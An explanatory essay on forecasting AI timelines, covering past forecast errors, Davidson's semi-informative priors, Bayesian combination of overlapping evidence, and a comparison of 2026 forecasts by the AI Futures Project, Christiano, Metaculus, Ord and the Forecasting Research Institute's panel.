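Many AI forecasts predict both what AI will be able to do and what will happen as a result. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that within five years computers would read medical scans better than radiologists and that the profession would disappear. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026) quotes him on why the profession did not disappear. He says that regulators have now approved around a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans, but that cheaper scans led hospitals to perform more of them. If AI halves the time a radiologist spends on each scan and the number of scans doubles, hospitals need as many radiologists as before. Hinton had also based his idea of the job on a former student who interpreted scans all day and avoided people, but most radiologists do much else.

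An Open Philanthropy analysis found a similar split in a Metaculus forecasting tournament with cash prizes, though its author said others had not thoroughly checked the work. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and published research and, to a lesser extent, the economic measures. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the commentator Hanania argues more generally that people who said AI would improve very fast were right, but that he has not yet seen the economic growth and job losses many of them also predicted.

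But some forecasts of real-world effects have been too slow. In Epoch AI's survey, even people who were bullish about AI forecast only half of the revenue that followed. Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure, but some forecasters' written reasons suggest that many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew about 4.8-fold. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year between them at the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Most of the panel Todd joined expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the true figure was 5.7%.

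Cautious forecasts of AI's broadest effects have been right so far. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd sees none. Observer cites unemployment of 5.7% among recent American graduates, against 4.4% overall, as an early sign, but that comparison doesn't show whether AI caused the gap. Forecasts of revenue, use, public concern and employment have varied in accuracy, so a forecaster needs a separate record for each. For example, having underestimated test scores is no reason to predict mass unemployment sooner.

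### Whether to correct for past errors

A run of forecasts of test scores that were too low may be weak grounds for raising the next one, because the errors may share a cause. If ten forecasts were independent and each was equally likely to be too high or too low, all ten would miss in the same direction only about two times in a thousand. But forecasts made in the same months about the same models are not independent. If all ten depended on whether the acceleration of 2024 would last, they amount to little more than one forecast, which would be too low half the time by chance.

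Such a correction can fail. Somebody who remembered Simon and Minsky in 2012 and pushed every date later to allow for hype would have done so just as neural networks began to improve rapidly. Muehlhauser examined whether past hype justified this kind of adjustment. He found that few experts had discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, and that the excitement of the 1980s mainly concerned commercial programs for narrow tasks, so there was no steady record of over-optimism to correct. Since 2020 the best-known error has gone the other way. The median forecast in Cotra's biological anchors report was about twenty years too late, according to Astral Codex Ten.

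It is better to correct the cause of a forecasting error than to shorten every forecast by a fixed fraction. Suppose a milestone is six doublings of the time horizon away. It would take 42 months at seven months per doubling and 24 months at four, so a forecaster who is unsure which trend will hold might say 33. If the faster trend then continues, the forecaster should revise the estimate to 24. Cutting another quarter because "forecasts always run late" gives 18 months, which assumes a doubling every three months. That further acceleration may be real, but it needs separate evidence, such as METR's findings at Anthropic, because the earlier errors are not evidence for it.

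Past errors are a better reason to widen a forecast than to shift it. Armstrong and Sotala recommended dramatically more uncertainty in any AI timeline. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about 2027 and 2030. He concluded from the replies that they were probably over-confident, before he could grade any of them. Some forecasts in the 2022 survey can already be scored, and they had the same fault. Eight milestones arrived before the dates by which researchers had given them a 10% chance.

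Accurately forecasting next year's test scores is also weak evidence of being right about the distant dates. Epoch AI compared forecasters in its 2025 survey who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. Those who expected them by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores, and the others were slightly more accurate, but the difference in accuracy was small enough to be chance. Some people also give late dates because they doubt that a high score brings AI much closer to doing the work, and we cannot settle that disagreement with test scores.

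## Combining the evidence into one forecast

A forecaster who wants a single probability can use Bayesian reasoning to combine test scores, AI's record on open-ended work, the speed of AI research and the opinions of other forecasters. The forecaster starts with a prior, which is a probability that seems reasonable before looking at any of this evidence, and raises or lowers it according to how strongly each piece of evidence points to an early date. The prior has to leave out what AI can do now, or that evidence will count twice.

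### A prior that ignores what AI can do

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, usually considered the start of AI research. Each year this person learns how many researchers worked on AI, how much compute they used, and that nobody has yet built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what probability this person should have assigned at the end of 2020 to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

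The simplest forecast treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If n trials have all failed, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. After 64 years without AGI, the chance of achieving it is 1 in 66 in the next year and about 20% over the next 16 years.

Davidson thinks 20% is much too high, because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in its first year and 91% within ten. Nobody who knew how ambitious research usually goes would have said that in 1956. He therefore replaces the 50% with a smaller first-year chance, written 1/(m + 1), which he chooses by looking at comparable projects. After n years without success, the formula becomes

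chance of success in the next k years = k / (n + m + k)

With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, m is 299. Seventy years had passed by 2026, so the chance for the next ten years is 10 / (70 + 299 + 10), or about 2.6%.

The formula reproduces Davidson's figures. With first-year chances of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 300 and 1 in 100, it gives AGI a 1.5%, 4.2% and 8.9% chance of arriving in the 16 years after 2020, and he reports 1%, 4% and 9%. Under the formula, seventy years of failure count little against AGI, lowering the chance for the following year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. A very low prior therefore assumes that, even in 1956, AGI was likely to take centuries.

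A 1956 start is debatable, since researchers then had almost no computing power. Davidson also tries 2000, around when researchers could first afford as much computing as a brain might do. The table applies both starting years to the decade after 2026.

| First-year chance | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 3.0% |
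| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The starting year matters a lot only when the first-year chance is high. The choice of comparison class matters more. One of Davidson's classes is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He lists 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. That median alone would imply a 1 in 76 chance in the first year and about a 6.5% chance over the next decade. But the list leaves out unfinished projects, so it makes success look quicker than it is. Davidson calls all his arguments from comparison classes fairly weak.

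A commenter on Open Philanthropy's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* noted that the same prior should apply to other technologies in these classes, such as mind reading or medicine that extends life faster than people age. If ten such technologies each had an independent 2.6% chance of arriving in the next decade, the chance of at least one arriving would be about 23%. That isn't absurd, but anyone who finds it too high should also lower the figure for AGI or explain why AI is different.

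One explanation is that the resources going into AI have grown unusually fast. Davidson allows for this by counting a trial as a fixed percentage increase in total research effort, or in the compute used for the largest systems, instead of a year. This puts many more trials in the near future and raises the 4% probability of AGI by 2036 to 8% using research effort and 15% using compute. His overall estimate gives each of the three versions a weight of 30% and keeps 10% for the possibility that AGI cannot be built. The result is 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.3 × 15, or about 8%, as he published. Other choices he found plausible gave 1% to 18%.

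Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the framework with diagrams. A reader of the LessWrong copy objected that research has no clear "first trial" and called the result useless. The objection is right about research, but Davidson replies that the trials are only a way of expressing ignorance. When he instead modelled AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order, the yearly probabilities after a few decades were within a factor of two of those from his trial-based model. That is close enough for a prior, which needs to be only roughly right before much stronger evidence comes in. The method also can't distinguish human-level science from a slightly easier or harder target.

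### Adding what AI can do now

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if human-level science is near, divided by the chance of seeing it if human-level science is far off.

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of reaching human-level science within ten years. AI systems then score near the maximum on a very hard mathematics test. She thinks this had a 90% chance of happening if AI will reach human-level science within ten years, and a 30% chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 3, so her odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%.

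Now she learns that a capability index has started rising faster, and gives this a ratio of 3 as well. If the two findings are independent, the odds become 9 to 9, or 50%. But the mathematics test may be one of the scores behind the index, or both may have risen because of the same change in training. In either case, she would learn little from the index beyond what the test showed. If she lowers the index's ratio to 1.2, the odds are 3.6 to 9, or 29%.

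| Prior | After the first finding | After both, if independent | After both, if they mostly overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 8% | 20% | 9% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% | 29% |
| 30% | 56% | 79% | 61% |

Raising Davidson's 2.6% to 50% takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 37, slightly more than three independent findings like these would supply. Evidence can also lower a forecast. If AI managers' failures in real shops are half as likely when human-level science is near as when it is not, observing them would lower a 25% forecast to 14%.

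The second number in each ratio is much harder to estimate than the first. We can expect test scores to rise if the date is near, but we also have to estimate how often they would rise just as fast in a world where AI then stalled on open-ended work for twenty years.

### Which evidence overlaps

METR's time horizons, the Epoch index and most benchmark scores measure the same models on mostly well-specified tasks, which developers train for directly. They should count as one strong piece of evidence, with each measure after the first adding a little. Todd's November estimate of a 30-to-40-hour time horizon adds nothing to Anthropic's capability index, because it was converted from that index. The results in mathematics are partly separate evidence because they show that high scores can turn into new research, but they come from work that can be checked unusually quickly.

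A forecaster can also count compute growth twice. The version of Davidson's prior that accounts for compute growth already includes some of the information in Cotra's forecast, so a forecaster who starts from that version should give Cotra's forecast less weight.

METR's report on Anthropic overlaps with what the companies had said about themselves. The blogger thezvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who changed their forecasts because of it should have done so months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI described their own pace. He has a point, but an outside check is still useful when a company has an interest in being believed. It would be more useful if the public could see the data. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Cotra, who works at METR, called for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete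 evidence".

Forecasters' opinions overlap the most, because forecasters read the same charts and each other's work. Mother Jones describes the people most worried about AI as a small world, in which Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, another prominent forecaster. If ten forecasters shorten their timelines after the same report, the evidence is much closer to one update than to ten. A commenter on Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026) tries to limit this problem by publishing probabilities that mostly leave out other people's views.

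The business experiments, the shadow evaluations and OpenAI's records of real research tasks overlap much less with the benchmarks, since they test judgement and persistence on untidy work. But they are few and small, and give only rough measurements. The benchmarks provide many precise measurements, though these largely repeat one another.

### What forecasters said in 2026

The AI Futures Project made the boldest of the detailed forecasts. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, its most aggressive forecaster, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. On 10 November, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all thought one would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which they call Top-Expert-Dominating AI, would exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

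They tried several methods, some of which depend on "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and judging the results.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI multiplies their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
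| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple feedback model by Davidson, if better software alone can sustain the loop | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the project's full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement among the six methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because most of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's internal figures. If Anthropic's progress in 2026 was a one-time jump, most of these dates are too early for the same reason. The straight-line method is the most persuasive because it doesn't assume further acceleration. The project published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, but thought they were very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

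Christiano helped invent a standard method for training chatbots, worked on AI safety for the US government, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a March 2026 remark quoted by Wiblin, he wrote in a personal capacity that "we no longer have strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI isn't coming soon". He added that a wait of one to four years is consistent with existing trends, but he gave no probability for those dates, so the remark is not a forecast.

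In Bayesian terms, Christiano had lost a reason to expect a late date. Suppose a 10% prior that transformative AI is near once fell to 2% because AI could not yet do hour-long tasks, which it very probably could have done if transformative AI were near. Once AI can do those tasks, the probability returns to 10%. Raising it further takes evidence that favours a near date.

According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano forecasts a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano argues that AI is starting to automate AI research as it has automated mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he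 thinks October's results in mathematics surpassed the previous decade's, and that he sees no evidence of a slowdown in the next four years. He grants that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, but it also attracts far more investment. The comparison with mathematics is his most original argument and the least tested, because AI researchers have no equivalent of Lean for checking whether an idea is good.

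Several forecasters who follow the field closely were less certain. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In July, before METR's report and October's mathematics, Wiblin thought fully automated AI research was imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He relies mainly on METR's time horizons, and allows for late dates partly because informed people disagree with him and partly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

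On 26 July 2026, the combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, was October 2032 for the "first general AI system", based on about 1,900 contributors. The criteria include a robotics test, so the system would need physical as well as intellectual abilities. *Broad timelines* notes that the site's average forecast of the wait for AGI had fallen from about 50 years to about 5 within five years, so the forecast has been unstable.

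Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median forecast for its arrival is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He argues that when well-informed people disagree for years, each should take seriously the possibility that the others are right. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) gives his more specific reasons. Ord thinks nobody knows how many abilities remain to be tested after AI saturates the current benchmarks, or what time horizon corresponds to AGI. He also expects spending and chip supplies to grow more slowly, and thinks rare new ideas may be necessary.

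The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates. *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey that repeatedly questions the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050. The panel's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

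The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. A forecaster who held both median views would therefore give only a 40% chance (half of 80%) of agreement by 2050, and would reach 50% some years later. Forecasters' answers also depend on how long they think the panel will take to recognise AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks sceptical members will hold out for five years should answer 2040.

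The panel has had trouble with such wording before. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how the institute corrected its report of another question after the blogger titotal pointed out the error. That question asked panellists what other panellists would answer, not what they themselves thought would happen. If everyone on a panel thought one outcome 60% likely, everyone would choose it, and a good prediction of the panel's vote would be 100%.

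AI Impacts' 2023 survey, whose median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is 2047, is the most dated forecast here because researchers answered it before reasoning models and useful agents existed.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
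| Christiano, reported by thezvi, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | No slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, including robotics | October 2032 | None |
| Astral Codex Ten, June 2026 | AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Median 2034 | None |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050 | If it happens before 2100 |
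| AI Impacts, 2023 | HLMI | Median 2047 | No major disruption to science |

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five types of expert and found that every group had shortened its estimates and that none seemed especially reliable.

The conditions attached to a forecast can matter as much as its date. If a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and a slowdown has a 30% chance, the overall chance is 45%. Each conditional forecast in the table needs this conversion before it can be compared with an unconditional one.

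### Disagreements about words and about evidence

Some of these dates differ because they refer to different events. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 without contradicting Ord's 2038, because his event also requires science to move twice as fast. He thinks that automating AI research probably won't set off runaway progress, and that even a brilliant system would at first lack practical experience and trust. He estimates that AI will become competent in senior jobs anywhere from six months to 20 years after superintelligence. Alexander's median estimate is that AI will take ten years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them. Both would therefore give considerably later dates for AI doing most office work.

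A commenter on Ord's essay objected that the example milestones in his definition, such as the ability to take over the world or a doubling of progress, might happen at very different times. Ord agreed that the milestones were vague, but replied that a precise definition can draw attention to details that don't matter. For example, a forecast of when AI will replace 99% of remote jobs depends on the last 1%, which may include jobs that the law reserves for people.

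Differing definitions cannot explain most of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The project forecasts AI that surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks, which is at least as demanding as the panel's target of AI that beats professionals at the 90th percentile. Yet the project gives its target a 35–65% chance of being met before 2028, while the panel's median is 2050. The panel's forecast might be a few years later because its target requires a majority to agree, and the panel also answered six months earlier. The rest of the gap must come from disagreement about evidence. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil also gave very different medians for the same event, the replacement of 99% of remote jobs, although their ranges overlapped a good deal.

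According to *Broad timelines*, in March 2026 Kokotajlo gave about a 10% chance that AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would exist by 2027. By Bayes' rule, the project's evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 5 to raise that to 35%, and 17 to raise it to 65%. The new evidence includes the mathematics results, stronger models and METR's report. The report was the largest single source, but METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. A ratio of 17 seems too high for evidence that uncertain. A ratio of 5 is defensible if the acceleration came mostly from AI and continued beyond one model.

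### What would change the forecasts

The people forecasting 2027 will soon find out whether they were right. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027, spread evenly over the year. If it has not arrived by the end of June, 30 of the 60 percentage points are gone, and the chance for the rest of the year is 30 out of the remaining 70, or 43%. If scores on Anthropic's index stop accelerating, that could show even sooner that the project is wrong. thezvi would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 if development continues at full speed.

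Naam's objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* can also be tested. If the length of real tasks that AI companies' agents complete 80% of the time begins to double every few months, the gap he describes will stop growing and his case for later dates will weaken. If that length still barely increases while benchmark horizons grow quickly, forecasters should discount the benchmarks more heavily.

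Wiblin says that if Andon Labs' shops made a profit and competed with human managers, he would take that as a big sign that AI was close to doing whole jobs. For Ord, much depends on whether AI research mostly consists of trying many small improvements, which present systems may manage, or needs rare creative ideas. An AI system that introduced a concept as fruitful as information theory would bear directly on that question, though people might take years to recognise it.

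Until such evidence arrives, a forecaster can average the views, weighting each by how much she trusts it. She should average probabilities rather than dates. If three equally credible forecasters put the chance of human-level science by 2030 at 70%, 30% and 5%, the average is 35%. If their median dates are 2027, 2038 and 2050, averaging those gives 2038, which hides a substantial chance of a much earlier date.

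The weights should then change with events, as they do in Davidson's calculation. Two forecasters might start with equal weight, one giving an event a 60% chance of happening in 2027 and the other giving it 5%. If it happens that year, the first should then have about 92% of the weight. If it doesn't, the first should keep about 30%, because that forecaster gave a 40% chance that it wouldn't.
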